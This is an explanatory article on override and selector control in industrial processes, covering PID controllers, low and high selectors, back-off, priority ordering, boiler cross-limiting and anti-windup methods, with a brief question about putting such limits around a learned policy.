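# Override and selector control: enforcing safety limits over a primary controller, from process plants to learned policies

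## What is an override controller, and what problem does it solve?

Override control, or selector control, is a method of running a machine or an industrial process in which several automatic controllers share one adjustable device, such as a valve or a pump. The primary controller maintains the normal objective, such as a steady flow. Each of the others is an override controller, which monitors a single limit, such as the lowest safe level in a tank, and takes over the device when the process comes close to that limit. A selector compares the controllers' commands and passes the smallest or the largest to the device. Wade's engineering textbook chapter *Override (Selector) Control* describes one variable governing in normal operation and another taking control in abnormal operation, which keeps the plant within its safety, process and equipment limits. Engineers use the method on distillation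 columns, boilers, pumps and jet engines.

### Feedback and the PID controller

*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines control as the active use of a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their desired values. For example, a pump may have to deliver a steady flow of liquid. The flow is the controlled variable, the measured quantity to be kept at a value or within a limit. Its desired value is the setpoint. The pump's speed is the manipulated variable, the quantity that the controller can set. If a filter downstream begins to clog, the flow drops, and the controller compares the new measurement with the setpoint and raises the speed. This loop of measuring, comparing and correcting is called feedback, and it works even when the cause of the drop is unknown.

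Most industrial feedback controllers are PID controllers, so called after the proportional, integral and derivative terms that they add together. With e for the error (setpoint minus measurement), the command u is

u = u₀ + K · [ e + (1/T) ∫ e dt + D · de/dt ]

where K is the gain, T the integral time, D the derivative time and u₀ a constant starting value, the bias.

The proportional term came into use first, in the 1920s, but on its own it can leave a lasting error. Suppose the pump normally meets its setpoint at 60% speed, but the clogged filter means it now needs 64%. With K = 1, and with each point of speed worth one point of flow, a purely proportional controller raises the speed only to 62%, and the flow stays two points short. Operators had to correct the bias by hand until instrument makers automated the job as "automatic reset", which became the integral term. With T = 2 minutes,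 an error of two points adds one point of speed per minute. The increase slows as the error shrinks and stops only when the error is zero, by which time the integral term alone supplies the four extra points of speed. Because it keeps adding while an error remains, the integral term in an override scheme can go on growing when its controller's command has no effect, which engineers call windup. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, and process engineers seldom use it.

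### One valve, two variables

A controller of this kind pairs one manipulated variable with one controlled variable. Plants often have more variables to control than valves to control them with. In Control Global's *Controlling two variables with one valve*, Simon Lucchini describes a steam main that feeds several pieces of equipment. One of them is a reboiler, the heater at the base of a distillation column, and a flow controller sets its steam valve. When the reboiler needs more steam, the valve opens, the pressure in the main falls, and other users, perhaps more important ones, run short. That one valve cannot hold both the flow and the pressure at chosen values.

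A controller can also push the process toward a limit it ignores. In the same article, the control consultant Béla Lipták describes a controller that adjusts a valve to maintain a booster pump's discharge pressure. If the suction pipe ruptures, the discharge pressure falls and the controller opens the valve further. This is the correct response to the drop in discharge pressure, but it lowers the suction pressure even more, enough to seriously damage the pump.

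A single controller acting on a weighted average of the two variables would hold neither. The problem can be solved because a limit, unlike a setpoint, allows any value on one side of it. The steam pressure needs no control while it is above its minimum, so the one valve can control the flow most of the time and switch to controlling the pressure only when the pressure reaches its minimum. Process engineers call a limit an active constraint while the process is being held at it, and the selector changes the controlled variable when the active constraint changes.

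### A pump, a tank and a low-select

Automation Forum's *Working of an Override Control* describes a tank fed with hot liquid that is close to boiling. A variable-speed pump sends the liquid from the tank to the process. If the level gets too low, the weight of liquid above the pump no longer keeps the inlet pressure high enough to stop the liquid from boiling inside the pump. A flow controller raises the pump speed when the flow is below its setpoint, and a level controller lowers the speed when the level falls. Both commands go to a low-select, a block that passes on the smaller of its inputs. A low-select is the right choice here because a slower pump is always safer for the tank.

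For example, Siemens' *Override Control* (2012), an application sheet for an industrial controller, suggests a purely proportional override for low level. The level controller's command falls from 100% to 0% as the level falls from 25% to 0%, so in that range the command is four times the level. Suppose the flow controller's setpoint requires 60% speed.

| Situation | Level | Level controller's command | Flow controller's command | Pump speed | Speed set by |
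|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 60% | 100% | 60% | 60% | Flow controller |
| Inflow drops, tank emptying | 20% | 80% | 60% | 60% | Flow controller |
| Commands meet | 15% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Either |
| Inflow still low, level steady | 10% | 40% | 60% or more | 40% | Level controller |
| Inflow back, tank refilling | 14% | 56% | 60% or more | 56% | Level controller |
| Tank recovering | 20% | 80% | 60% | 60% | Flow controller |

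While the tank is fairly full, the level controller's command is high, so the low-select passes the flow controller's lower command to the pump. As the tank empties, the level controller's command falls. It equals the flow controller's command at a level of 15%, and below that level it sets the pump speed. The pump slows until it draws out only as much as comes in. If the inflow is what the pump moves at 40% speed, the level settles at 10%. The flow is then well below its setpoint, but the low-select does not pass on the flow controller's command for more speed.

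Refilling reverses the sequence. As more liquid arrives, the level rises and the level controller's command rises with it, so the pump speeds up. Just past 60% speed, the flow exceeds its setpoint and the flow controller's command drops below the level controller's. The low-select then passes the flow controller's command to the pump without an operator having to reset anything, and the tank keeps filling. This assumes that the flow controller's integral term has not wound up in the meantime. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, says people are less likely to have noticed that a selector also switches back, so that it stops controlling the constraint once the disturbance has gone.

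The override takes over when the two commands cross, whether or not the level has passed 15%, so the hand-over point depends on the load. With the pump running at 80%, the override would take over when the level falls to 20%, but at 40% it would not take over until the level falls to 10%. An override controller with an integral term takes over when its variable reaches the override setpoint, whatever the load, if engineers feed the selected command back to both controllers, as Siemens does for the pressure limit on a distillation column.

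### Hard limits, soft limits and back-off

How close to a limit the override should act depends on what happens if the process crosses it. For a soft limit, in Skogestad's usage, only the average over time matters, so the setpoint can equal the limit, and an integral term will bring the average to it. The process must never cross a hard limit, even for a moment. Since every real controller overshoots and every instrument has some error, the setpoint must be some distance from a hard limit. This distance is called the back-off. For an upper limit, it is B = y_max − y_s, where y_max is the limit and y_s is the setpoint.

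The pump's limit falls somewhere between the two. *Controlling Centrifugal Pumps* (Driedger, 1995) explains that bubbles form where the pressure drops below the liquid's vapour pressure. When they reach a region of higher pressure, they collapse and produce minute, very fast jets that erode any surface they strike. This process, called cavitation, eventually destroys even the hardest materials, but Driedger adds that most pumps tolerate brief periods of it without noticeable damage. The usual back-off is about one metre of liquid above the minimum the pump requires. Some margin would be prudent even with perfect control, because the limit moves. Warmer liquid has a higher vapour pressure, so the pump can come close to cavitation with no change on the pressure gauge.

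Back-off costs money when the plant earns most at the limit. Skogestad gives the loss as λ · B, where B is the back-off and λ is the shadow price of the constraint, the profit forgone for each unit of distance from it. If a reactor has an upper limit of 200°C and its temperature swings by 6 degrees either way, its setpoint can be no higher than 194°C. If better tuning cuts the swings to 2 degrees, the setpoint can move to 198°C, and if a degree is worth $50 an hour, the plant gains $200 an hour. Control engineers call this approach "squeeze and shift". Where the limit is the bottleneck of a whole plant, back-off reduces production, and Aske, in a thesis on plant throughput, calls that loss unrecoverable.

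An override needs its own back-off. Siemens points out that the command from a proportional override must reach its extreme before the variable reaches a hard limit. The settings in the table stop the pump only when the tank is empty, so they don't meet this requirement if the pump can't safely run with the level below 5%. Moving the range up, so that the command falls from 100% at a level of 30% to zero at 5%, would fix this.

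### What a selector does that a clamp or a shutdown does not

A simpler way to protect the tank would be to cap the pump's speed at a fixed value. *Limit, Selector, and Override Controls*, from IAMechatronics, notes that such a clamp takes a single input, whereas a selector compares several. The clamp doesn't respond to the tank level. With a clamp at 40% speed, the plant would lose a third of the desired flow on every day that the tank is full, and the tank would still run dry if the inflow then fell to what the pump moves at 30%. A clamp is the right tool when the limit is on the manipulated variable itself, and every valve has one built in at its fully open position. A limit on a measured variable such as level or pressure needs a controller, because the valve position that satisfies the limit keeps changing.

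Another option is to stop the pump when the level gets too low, which protects the pump but also stops production and requires someone to restart the process. Siemens says an override will instead "pinch back" the process gradually and stop intervening when conditions return to normal, since running some way off the setpoint is generally better than not running. Siemens calls overrides "soft" constraints and shutdowns "hard" ones, referring to how the plant enforces a limit rather than whether the process may briefly cross it. Plants commonly have both. In Lipták's example of a steam line, a pressure controller first overrides the flow controller, and an alarm or a shutdown follows only if the pressure keeps rising to a second, higher limit. Driedger considers a low-level shutdown switch essential for a pump that draws from a vessel, and wants it separate from any level control device, as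 part of what is called a trip system.

### From selector relays to academic neglect

Selectors are about as old as the PID controller. Skogestad dates their arrival to the 1930s, and Donald Eckman described selective control in a 1945 textbook for industry. Plants then sent commands as air pressure, and a selector was a pneumatic relay that let through the higher or the lower of two pressures. Today it is usually a software block. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2020), in *Systematic design of active constraint switching using selectors*, note that any standard digital control system includes one.

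Engine control developed along a similar path. According to NASA, the GE I-A, an American jet engine of 1942, had a governor that set the fuel flow, with a minimum-flow stop to keep the flame from going out and a maximum-flow schedule to prevent overheating. These limits were closer to clamps than to override controllers. The pilot had to prevent stall, a breakdown of the airflow through the compressor, by following cue cards on how to move the throttle. Later aircraft engines use chains of minimum and maximum selectors to stay within their limits during sudden throttle movements. *Reducing Conservatism in Aircraft Engine Response Using Conditionally Active Min-Max Limit Regulators* describes this arrangement as inherently conservative, with responses slower than they need to be.

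*Constraint control on distillation columns*, a 1970 paper by Maarleveld and Rijnsdorp, is the standard reference in the process industries. It described override schemes on an industrial column. Skogestad cites it for the more general idea that the most important part of running a plant economically is usually finding the active constraints and holding the process at them.

University researchers mostly took no interest in these industrial schemes, and Skogestad gives three reasons. They expected more general methods to replace them, first the optimal control theory of the 1960s and then model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly uses a dynamic model of the process to calculate the best sequence of moves. They also found the schemes ad hoc and hard to analyse, since a system that switches between controllers can oscillate or even behave chaotically. Finally, they tended to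 neglect the question of which variable to pair with which valve, a gap that the chemical engineer Alan Foss had complained about in 1973. Skogestad says this led to a "myth", lasting about 40 years, that handling constraints well requires a model, and admits to having believed it until about ten years ago.

This history comes from an advocate, and the neglect was not total. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad themselves cite stability studies of selectors from the early 1980s. Skogestad also grants that model-based control is better for some processes, particularly those with many interacting variables. But the complaint about design seems fair, because selectors had been in use for decades and Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad could find no systematic procedure for choosing between a low-select and a high-select. Engineers relied on experience instead.

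An engineer could replace the primary controller with a learned policy, which is a controller whose rule for choosing actions came from data or from trial and error in reinforcement learning. Would the selectors and override controllers around it then keep the plant within its limits whatever the policy commanded? What would have to be true of the plant and the overrides to guarantee that?

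## How do low and high selectors decide which limit wins?

A selector protects a limit only if it is the right type, low or high. The level controller in the tank example works because its command goes to a low-select. If it went to a high-select and the level were down at 10%, the selector would pass the flow controller's 60% instead of the level controller's 40%, and the pump would keep emptying the tank. With the tank full, the selector would pass the level controller's 100%, and the pump would run at top speed unnecessarily.

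The rule, as Skogestad gives it, is to use a low-select for limits met by a small value of the manipulated variable (the "input") and a high-select for limits met by a large value. To sort the limits, an engineer needs to know whether each is an upper or a lower limit, and whether the controlled variable rises or falls when the input increases, which is called the sign of the process gain.

| | Raising the input raises the variable | Raising the input lowers the variable |
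|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | Low-select | High-select |
| Lower limit | High-select | Low-select |

Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad apply the rule to a gas turbine whose fuel flow must deliver a set power. More fuel raises the rotational speed, which has an upper limit, and reduces the air pressure at the inlet, which has a lower limit. These two limits and the maximum fuel rate go to a low-select. More fuel also raises the pressure in the engine, which has a lower limit, so this limit needs a high-select. Assigning the limits to selectors requires only the direction of each effect, not a model of the engine.

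If all the limits fall in the same group, one kind of selector is enough and the limits can't conflict, because a command that is low enough (or high enough) satisfies them all. Skogestad describes a plant that separates the gas and liquid from a well and handles seven limits with low-selects alone, since cutting the feed eventually satisfies all seven.

All this assumes that the gain for each variable keeps the same sign at every operating point. If opening a valve raised a temperature at low loads but lowered it at high loads, an upper limit on that temperature would need a low selector at low loads and a high selector at high loads. A fixed selector would sometimes push the process further past the limit.

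Although the limits apply to measurements, the selector compares the controllers' commands, because commands to the same pump share a scale and measurements such as level and temperature do not. A selector can compare measurements directly when they are similar and share one limit, such as the temperatures along a reactor. It then passes the highest temperature to a single controller, an arrangement known as auctioneering.

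### The largest and smallest allowed inputs

Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad turned the rule into three theorems about a process that has settled. For each limit i, let uᵢ be the input that would hold the variable exactly at that limit. Then define

U = the smallest uᵢ among the limits that need a small input

L = the largest uᵢ among the limits that need a large input

U, the largest allowed input, comes from a low-select because the input must satisfy every upper limit. If one limit allows a pump to run at up to 70% and another at up to 55%, only speeds up to 55% satisfy both. L, the smallest allowed input, comes from a high-select because the input must also satisfy every lower limit. The primary controller supplies a third number, u₀, the input that would best serve the normal objective if there were no limits.

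By the first theorem, on feasibility, one input can satisfy all the limits only if L ≤ U, because one group of limits requires an input of at most U and the other requires an input of at least L.

The second theorem gives the best input when the limits are compatible. It is the middle value of the three:

u = mid(L, u₀, U)

If u₀ lies between L and U, the plant can use it. Otherwise, the best choice is the nearer bound, provided that the cost keeps rising as the input moves away from u₀. This result applies at steady state, not in the minutes after a disturbance. In a running plant, the idle controllers' commands also differ from their uᵢ, and their integral terms must be corrected to keep those commands close enough to be useful.

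A plant can compute the middle value with a mid-selector, or with a low-select and a high-select in series, in either order:

low-select first: u = max(L, min(u₀, U))

high-select first: u = min(U, max(u₀, L))

The third theorem covers conflicts, where L is greater than U and no input satisfies every limit. The three arrangements then behave differently, as Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad illustrate with six numerical cases.

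| Smallest allowed, L | Largest allowed, U | Desired, u₀ | Mid-selector | Low-select first, high-select last | High-select first, low-select last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

In the first three rows the limits are compatible, so the wiring makes no difference. In the fourth row, one group of limits requires an input of at least 10 and the other an input of at most 1. With the high-select last, the output is 10, which satisfies the first group and violates the second. With the low-select last, the output is 1 and the reverse happens. The mid-selector passes on the desired value of 5, which violates both.

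### Why the order of the selectors is a ranking

The last selector takes priority because no later block can change its output. A high-select at the end never passes a value below L, so the limits that need a large input always hold, and the others hold only when they allow an input of at least L. Choosing the selector order therefore means choosing which hazard to accept when the limits conflict. On the gas turbine, Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad put the low-select last, so the speed and inlet pressure limits and the maximum fuel rate take priority over the minimum engine pressure.

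They also simulated a pipe with one valve, aiming to maximize the flow of liquid. The flow could not exceed 10 kg/s, and the pressure after the valve had to stay between 1.5 and 2.5 bar. For 300 seconds, outside pressures made it impossible to respect both the flow limit and the minimum pressure. With the high-select last, the flow exceeded its maximum. With the low-select last, the pressure fell below its minimum. The two versions behaved identically the rest of the time, so watching the plant in ordinary conditions would not have shown which one was installed.

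The mid-selector's advantage is that it needs L and U as separate signals, so the plant can check for a conflict by comparing them. It also allows a compromise that breaks both limits by a chosen amount. But it lets the primary controller decide how to resolve the conflict. In the last three rows of the table, the mid-selector's output changes with u₀, while the outputs of the two series arrangements stay the same. It is hard to see why a primary controller that nobody fully trusts, such as a learned policy, should decide which safety limit to break.

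The fully open and fully closed positions of a valve also act as a low-select and a high-select, respectively. They come after all the other selectors, and engineers cannot move them. Even a limit with top priority in the control system can therefore fail if enforcing it would require the valve to move further than it can.

Reyes-Luá and Skogestad, in *Systematic Design of Active Constraint Switching Using Classical Advanced Control Structures*, recommend writing down the ranking before drawing any selectors. Their typical list starts with the physical limits of valves and pumps, followed by critical limits, such as a maximum pressure, and then less critical ones, such as a minimum flow that keeps the packing in a column wet. The desired production rate is near the bottom, and setpoints that only save money come last. As conditions get worse, the control system gives up the lowest-ranked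 items first. The middle of the list varies from plant to plant, and production often outranks lesser limits such as the purity of a by-product.

### A barn with one fan and one heater

Skogestad's 2026 example of a barn for 80 cows shows how such a ranking behaves over a wide range of conditions. A fan brings in fresh air, which lowers both the carbon dioxide level and the temperature. The cows are happy below 1000 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide and between 5 and 20°C. They are freezing and unhappy below 0°C, and they get sick above 3000 ppm. The barn also has a heater, which is expensive to run. In normal weather the fan runs at its desired speed of 50%.

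Each limit has its own controller for the fan. The rule sorts them as follows:

- A fast fan satisfies the limits of 1000 ppm, 3000 ppm and 20°C, so these need high-selects.
- A slow fan satisfies the limits of 5°C and 0°C, so these need low-selects.

The two groups can conflict on a cold day, so the order matters. If F(5°C) stands for the fan speed that the 5°C controller commands, and so on for the others, the fan's command amounts to

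fan = max{ F(3000 ppm), min[ F(0°C), max( F(1000 ppm), F(20°C), min( F(5°C), 50% ) ) ] }

Priority rises from the inside of the formula to the outside. The innermost block compares the desired 50% with the command from the 5°C controller. Skogestad recommends always feeding a desired value into the first selector, because otherwise nothing would determine the fan speed in mild weather, when no limit is active. The 1000 ppm limit can override the 5°C limit, the 0°C limit can override the 1000 ppm limit, and the 3000 ppm limit can override everything. Skogestad ranked individual thresholds, and temperature and air quality each appear at more than one level, so neither variable has overall priority.

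The heater has its own temperature controller, with a setpoint of 4°C. The table gives the settled state for a range of outdoor temperatures.

| Outside (°C) | Inside (°C) | CO₂ (ppm) | Fan (%) | Heater (%) | What the fan holds | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20.0 | 765 | 77.2 | 0 | 20°C maximum | Desired fan speed |
| 10 | 17.2 | 950 | 50.0 | 0 | Desired fan speed | Nothing |
| 5 | 12.2 | 950 | 50.0 | 0 | Desired fan speed | Nothing |
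| 0 | 7.2 | 950 | 50.0 | 0 | Desired fan speed | Nothing |
| −2.5 | 5.0 | 977 | 47.6 | 0 | 5°C minimum | Desired fan speed |
| −5 | 4.0 | 1000 | 45.6 | 25.7 | 1000 ppm maximum | 5°C minimum |
| −10 | 2.6 | 1000 | 45.6 | 100 | 1000 ppm maximum | 5°C minimum and heater setpoint |
| −20 | 0.0 | 1492 | 24.4 | 100 | 0°C minimum | 1000 ppm maximum |
| −30 | 0.0 | 2487 | 12.3 | 100 | 0°C minimum | 1000 ppm maximum |
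| −40 | −6.4 | 3000 | 9.7 | 100 | 3000 ppm maximum | 0°C minimum |

As the weather cools from 0°C, the control system first gives up the desired fan speed. At −2.5°C outside, slowing the fan slightly is enough to keep the barn at 5°C, at no cost. But the slower fan lets carbon dioxide build up, and the 1000 ppm controller soon stops the fan from slowing further.

At −5°C the two limits conflict. L and U can be calculated from Skogestad's equations for the heat and carbon dioxide in the barn. Without the heater, keeping the barn at 5°C would require a fan speed of at most 33%, while keeping carbon dioxide below 1000 ppm requires at least 45.6%. The high-select comes later in the chain, so the fan runs at 45.6% and the barn falls below the 5°C limit, settling at about 2.8°C without the heater. Running the heater at a quarter of its power raises the temperature to 4°C.

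When it is −10°C outside, the heater is at full power and can no longer control the indoor temperature, which drifts down to 2.6°C. This is acceptable until the indoor temperature reaches 0°C. The low-select for freezing then overrides the 1000 ppm controller and slows the fan, so carbon dioxide rises steadily as it gets colder outside. At −40°C, holding the indoor temperature at 0°C would require a fan speed of about 6% and push carbon dioxide above 4000 ppm. The last high-select keeps the fan at 9.7%, which lets the indoor temperature fall below freezing to prevent carbon dioxide from making the cows sick.

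The control scheme contains none of the outdoor temperatures in the table and has no outdoor thermometer. Each hand-over happens when two commands cross, as in the tank. This saves a lot of design work, since n limits can in principle produce 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive limits. Reyes-Luá and Skogestad point out that the designer only needs to know which switches to expect, not where they will occur.

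When it is hot enough outside, the fan reaches 100% and the selectors can't keep the barn below 20°C. Skogestad puts this point at an outside temperature of about 18°C, although the model's equations give about 16°C. The suggested remedy is to spray the cows with water, which would add a third input.

### Air and fuel in a boiler

Boilers use the same rule to enforce one limit through two inputs. A burner with too little air produces carbon monoxide and leaves unburned fuel in the exhaust gas, which can ignite by itself when it meets fresh air. With too much air, it wastes fuel heating air that goes up the stack. A fixed ratio of air to fuel works well while the load is steady, but it becomes dangerous when the load changes because the fuel valve and air damper move at different speeds.

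The usual solution is cross-limiting. Siemens' *Full-Metered, Cross-Limited Control* (2012) calls it the standard arrangement for steam boilers. A pressure controller on the steam line sets the firing demand, and the system measures fuel and air on a common scale, so that 60% air is the right amount for 60% fuel. A small fuel flow prevents a fuel-rich mixture, so fuel gets a low-select. A large air flow prevents it too, so air gets a high-select. The crossing is in what each selector compares with the demand:

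fuel setpoint = min(demand, measured air)

air setpoint = max(demand, measured fuel)

Suppose the demand jumps from 50% to 80% and later drops back.

| Moment | Demand | Measured air | Measured fuel | Air setpoint | Fuel setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Demand jumps | 80 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| On the way up | 80 | 65 | 62 | 80 | 65 |
| Steady | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
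| Demand drops | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| On the way down | 50 | 68 | 65 | 65 | 50 |

When the demand jumps, the air setpoint goes straight to 80%, but the fuel setpoint stays at 50% because there is only enough air for that much fuel. The fuel can then rise only as fast as the air does. When the demand drops, the fuel setpoint falls at once and the air follows. Houtz and Cooper note that the burner temporarily gets extra air whether the demand rises or falls, which wastes some heat but avoids carbon monoxide and unburned fuel. *User's Guide to Automatic Boiler Controls* (Kirts, 1984), a US Navy manual from the pneumatic era, describes the same sequence of air and fuel changes. GlobalSpec's *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition* adds that this matters on ships because captains can face heavy penalties for puffs of smoke in port.

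The same two selectors cover some mechanical failures. If the air damper jams at 60% while the demand is 80%, the low-select holds the fuel at 60%. If the fuel valve jams at 70% while the demand falls to 40%, the high-select holds the air at 70%. The high-select for air has a third input, a fixed minimum. Yokogawa's *YS1700 Boiler Combustion Control* sets it at 25% of full span, as the National Fire Protection Association code requires, so that some air keeps flowing even if the controller loses its signals.

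Skogestad regards cross-limiting as a special invention because its selectors act only while the load is changing. Once the boiler settles, both selectors pass the demand, and it runs as it would without them. In the barn, by contrast, a selector changes what the fan controls for as long as the weather stays cold.

The protection also depends on an accurate air measurement. Many boilers correct that measurement using an oxygen analyser in the stack. If the analyser reads too high, the air flow looks larger than it is and the low-select lets through too much fuel. Houtz and Cooper advise limiting how far the analyser can shift the signal, since analysers fail more often than the other parts of the system.

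### When a second input has to take over

Selectors can't make the fan keep the barn both warm and well ventilated at −5°C. Either warmth or ventilation must be sacrificed unless a second input is free to maintain one of them, as the heater does.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing which input controls which variable. Reyes-Luá and Skogestad advise pairing an input that is likely to reach its physical limit with a variable that the plant can stop controlling if necessary. They tested this in a simulated process that mixes air with methanol, in which the air blower could deliver at most 25,800 kg an hour. In one version, the blower controlled the total flow and the methanol valve controlled the mixture. When the flow setpoint rose by 10%, the blower reached its maximum and the flow fell short, but the mixture stayed right without extra logic. In the other version, the blower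 controlled the mixture. When the blower reached its maximum, the methanol kept increasing and the mixture went over its limit. Fixing this required a second controller path to the methanol valve and a low-select to give the mixture priority over the flow.

Split-range control is the oldest way of transferring control of a variable from one input to another, and dates back to at least the 1940s. A single controller drives two devices in turn. For example, to heat a house with cheap hot water and expensive electricity, the first half of the controller's range might open the hot-water valve from 0 to 100%, and the second half might turn up the electric heater. The temperature keeps a single setpoint throughout. Split-range control has two drawbacks: both devices must share one integral time, even if one acts much more slowly, and the engineer must know in advance where the first device reaches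 its limit.

In the barn, the fan stops being available for temperature control when the 1000 ppm controller takes it over, and nobody knows in advance at what fan speed that will happen, because it depends on the number of cows. Skogestad therefore gives the heater its own controller with a slightly lower setpoint. *Split parallel control* (Forsman, Adlouni and Skogestad, 2025) proposes that name for the method and describes it as common in industry but little known among academics. In the paper's version of the house, the hot-water controller has a setpoint of 23°C and the electric one has a setpoint of 22°C. On most days the hot water keeps the house at 23°C, so the electric heater stays off. On a very cold day the hot water reaches 100%, the temperature starts to fall, and at about 22°C the electric heater comes on. Because the fall in temperature triggers the switch, the method works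 no matter why the first input can no longer control the temperature.

The drawback of separate setpoints is a gap in which nothing controls the variable. In the barn, the gap lies between 5 and 4°C, which by Skogestad's equations corresponds to outdoor temperatures from about −2.8 to −3.8°C. Sometimes the gap is useful. Forsman and colleagues describe a high-pressure steam line that normally feeds a turbine, with a setpoint of 50 bar, and has a vent to the atmosphere with a setpoint of 54 bar. The gap lets a brief pressure surge pass without wasting steam. But if the setpoints are too close together, both controllers can be active at once and counteract each other. In one simulation with deliberately aggressive tuning, the system settled with setpoints of 50 and 52 but oscillated indefinitely with setpoints of 50 and 51.

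A third option, valve position control, uses the second input to keep the first one away from its limit. The first input then never loses control of its variable, but the plant can't use that input's full range. In the methanol simulation, this method held the blower at 95% of its capacity, which reduced production somewhat.

Each of these methods needs a second input that is free, or one whose present job matters less. In a distillation column that Reyes-Luá and Skogestad studied, the purity of both products and the boiling rate all reach their limits once the feed rises to 1.68 moles per second. Holding all three limits takes all three of the column's available inputs, including the feed, so the production rate has to be given up. Skogestad concedes that assigning each limit to one particular input can also create conflicts that a scheme coordinating all the inputs would have avoided. In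 some plants, nothing can be given up. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad write that if the pipe could tolerate neither too much flow nor too little pressure, the safety system would have to step in, though the back-off would probably delay this.

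## How does an idle controller stay ready to take over?

While a selector passes one controller's command, the others keep calculating but can't reduce their own errors, so any integral terms they have wind up. When the process reaches the limit, the override controller's command may be so far from the selected one that it needs minutes to catch up.

### Windup in numbers

The proportional level override in the tank example has no integral term, so it can't wind up, but its hand-over point moves with the load. Suppose an engineer replaces it with a PI controller, which has a proportional and an integral term, to hold the level at 20% whatever the inflow. Its command is

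u = K · e + b, with b changing at a rate of (K/T) · e

where e is the level minus 20%, and b, the bias, is the integral term plus the constant u₀.

In this invented example, K is 2 and T is 100 seconds. The level is steady at 30%, the flow controller is running the pump at 60%, and the bias b starts at 60%. The error of 10 points adds 20 points to the command through the proportional term and raises b by 0.2 points every second. After 300 seconds the inflow drops, and the level starts to fall by 0.1 points a second.

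| Time (s) | Level (%) | Proportional term | Bias | Level controller's command (%) | Pump speed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | +20 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 10 | 30 | +20 | 62 | 82 | 60 |
| 60 | 30 | +20 | 72 | 92 | 60 |
| 300 | 30 | +20 | 120 | 140 | 60 |
| 400 | 20 | 0 | 130 | 130 | 60 |
| 583 | 1.7 | −36.6 | 96.6 | 60 | 60 |

The level reaches its limit at 400 seconds, when the level controller's command is still 130%. The command takes another 183 seconds to fall to 60%, and by then the tank is almost empty.

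Capping the bias at 100% would shorten the delay to about 124 seconds, but the level would still fall to 7.6%. Skogestad notes that a simple cap is enough for most control loops. In an ordinary loop, the command stops having an effect when the valve is fully open or fully closed, and the engineer knows those positions in advance. In an override scheme, the engineer can't know that point in advance because it depends on what another controller is commanding at the time.

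Smith (2010), in *Advanced Process Control*, simulated a chemical reactor with a water-cooled jacket. One controller adjusts the water valve to hold the reactor at 150°F. An override keeps the water leaving the jacket below 130°F, because hotter water would deposit scale. A high-select sends the larger of the two controllers' commands to the valve. As the reaction slowed, the reactor needed less cooling, so the valve closed and the water got hotter. The water passed 130°F after about 120 minutes, but the override's command had wound down to its lower limit of −2%, so the override took over about 25 minutes late. The water overshot its limit by 2.9°F.

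Windup also delays the return to normal control. When the reaction sped up again in Smith's simulation, the override kept control of the valve for about 30 minutes too long because the reactor temperature controller had wound down while idle. The reactor overshot its setpoint by nearly 3°F.

### Matching the bias to the selected command

Let u_sel be the command that the selector is passing. An idle override takes over when its own command reaches u_sel, which happens when

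K · e = u_sel − b

If the bias equals the selected command, the right-hand side is zero, so the override takes over exactly at its setpoint. In the illustration, the bias was 70 points too high when the level reached 20%.

An idle controller's bias has to follow the selected command. Stopping the integration is not enough, because the frozen bias loses its relationship to the process load over time, as Shinskey (2006) explains in *The power of external-reset feedback*. If the level controller's bias stays at 60% while the flow controller raises the pump speed to 80%, the override takes over at a level of 30%, ten points too early. If the speed falls to 40%, it takes over at 10%, ten points too late. Engineers have three common ways of making the bias follow the command.

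**Back-calculation**, which Skogestad recommends and credits to Åström and Hägglund, adds a second term to the integral:

rate of change of b = (K/T) · e + (1/T_t) · (u_sel − u)

When the controller is selected, u equals u_sel and the new term disappears. When the controller is idle, the new term pulls its command toward the selected one, at a speed set by the tracking time T_t. With a steady error, the two terms balance when

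u − u_sel = K · e · T_t/T

A shorter tracking time keeps the idle command closer to the selected one. With T_t = 50 seconds in the tank illustration, the idle command settles 10 points above the pump speed, and the override takes over when the falling level reaches 23.6%. With T_t = 100 seconds, equal to the integral time, it takes over at 20%.

A very short tracking time makes the override intervene unnecessarily. With T_t = 5 seconds, the idle command is only one point above the pump speed. A sudden dip of half a point in the measured level, perhaps from a ripple on the surface, would trigger a takeover even with the tank ten points above its limit. Skogestad suggests a tracking time of half the integral time as a reasonable choice in many cases.

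Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, used simulations to find the best tracking time for different disturbances, tunings and amounts by which the valve fell short. The best value was always shorter than the integral time. When the valve fell only slightly short, correcting the bias fully at every calculation worked best. But they studied a single controller whose valve had reached its end position, where leaving the limit too early somewhat reduces that controller's performance. An override that acts too early also takes control of the pump from the flow controller, so their result is weak evidence for a very short tracking time here.

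**Integral tracking** sets the idle controller's bias equal to the selected command each time the controller runs, so that

u = u_sel + K · e

The two commands are equal when e is zero, so the override takes over at its setpoint. When Smith repeated the reactor simulation with integral tracking, the override's command started at 19.0% instead of −2%. The 19.0% is the selected command of 27.3% minus 0.5 points for each of the 16.6 degrees between the water temperature and its limit. The override took over when the water reached 130°F, with minimal overshoot.

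**External reset feedback** makes the bias follow the selected command with a lag equal to the integral time:

T · (rate of change of b) = u_sel − b

This equation applies to every controller at all times, selected or not. For the selected controller, u_sel is its own command, K · e + b, so the right side reduces to K · e, which is ordinary integral action. For an idle controller, the equation moves the bias toward the command that the pump or valve is receiving. Back-calculation with T_t = T gives the same equation, which is why Skogestad treats external reset as a special case of back-calculation.

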